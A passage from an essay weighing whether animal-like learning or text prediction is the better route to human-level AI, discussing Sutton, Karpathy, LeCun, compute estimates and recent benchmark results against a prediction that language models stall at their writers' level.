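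An artificial human would also need more experience than an artificial mouse. A mouse matures in about two months and a human in about eighteen years, roughly a hundred times as long. If training computation grows with both network size and the amount of experience, as it roughly does for language models, an artificial human would need about 120,000 times as much computation as an artificial mouse. That might be affordable, but "easy to scale" would then describe only the design, because training would be far more expensive.

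The timing of evolution gives the prediction some support. The ancestors of mice and humans separated perhaps 90 million years ago, more than 400 million years after the first brains, so most of the time between the first brains and humans passed before evolution got beyond small mammals. But evolution isn't directed toward intelligence, so the time it took is a weak measure of difficulty. And only one of the thousands of mammal species descended from that early period can do algebra, which suggests that the later step may have been hard too.

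### Squirrels, cats and ghosts

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, holds a view close to cubefox's. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language only a thin layer on top. A squirrel learns by acting and adjusting to what happens, without being shown examples of the right action. A language model starts by imitating what people wrote and gets no feedback from the world when it is wrong.

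The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy replied the following month in an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*. He pointed out that a newborn zebra can run around within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, because evolution supplied most of the skill. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they use prediction of internet text as a crude substitute. He compared the result to a ghost rather than an animal because it imitates the people who wrote the text. He left open whether further training would make these systems more like animals.

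Karpathy's reply weakens Sutton's argument against starting from text, because animals don't start from nothing either. But it doesn't show that text is as good a starting point as the one evolution provides. A zebra inherits a body and brain prepared for the physical world, and the tests of core knowledge suggest that such preparation is what language models have most often lacked.

Yann LeCun also takes animals as his model, and has long said that a house cat understands the physical world better than the best language models do. He supports this with a calculation about a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second,

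16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much data as the text used to train a very large language model. LeCun concludes that systems should learn from video and other sensory data. The calculation shows that text isn't the only large source, but a byte of video usually contains much less that is new than a byte of text, since one moment looks much like the next. Children who are born blind also learn to reason and speak with far less data of this kind.

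LeCun and cubefox both expect prediction of the physical world to supply what text can't. V-JEPA2-G follows LeCun's approach, and its result on impossible events is modest, so prediction alone hasn't done this yet. A cat also chooses where to look and pushes things off tables, and learning from the effects of such actions may be what's missing, as Sutton would expect.

### Whether language models stall at the level of their text

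Cubefox pairs the mouse prediction with a claim that language models can't scale in the same way. Cubefox argues that the physical world sets no limit on how much an animal can learn by predicting it, while human text can't reflect more intelligence than its writers have. Models that learn by predicting text should therefore improve ever more slowly once they reach their writers' level. Cubefox took the disappointing results of Orion, a large model OpenAI was developing in 2024, as a sign that this slowdown had begun.

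A model that learns from millions of people can be right more often than any one of them because their mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a perfect imitator of one person would be no cleverer than that person. Suppose five writers each answer a type of question correctly 70 percent of the time and make their errors independently. A model that gives the majority's answer will be right about 84 percent of the time. Following the majority doesn't help where nearly everybody makes the same mistake.

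Text can also be harder to predict than to write. An author can multiply two large prime numbers and print the product followed by the primes, but a reader has to factorise the product to predict what comes next. A model may never learn to do this, so the example shows that a model trained on text could in principle surpass the people who wrote it, but not that training achieves this in practice.

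Scores continued to rise after Cubefox's prediction. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146 in June 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155 in February 2026. Their uncertainty ranges, 143 to 152 and 153 to 163, don't overlap. In July, Kimi reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3 percent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from so many subjects that no one person could answer most of them.

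Those results are evidence that a model isn't limited to what an individual writer knows, but it could still be limited to what people have collectively written, since an expert already knew the answer to each exam question. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution to an open problem in mathematics is better evidence against that second limit, because no text contained the solution.

Cubefox had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that training a model to reason at length is like teaching a person to think for longer, which doesn't make the person more intelligent. But if raw intelligence means how hard a problem a system can solve, a model that solves harder problems after such training has more of it. Reinforcement learning also rewards answers for being correct, not for resembling what a person wrote, so the original argument about imitation doesn't apply to it.

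The prediction may still be true of models trained only to predict text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The 2026 scores can't show whether such models would have stalled, because the leading models receive both kinds of training. Reinforcement learning took those models further, and it is also the method Sutton recommends, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, whereas a mouse that tries a door sees the result directly.
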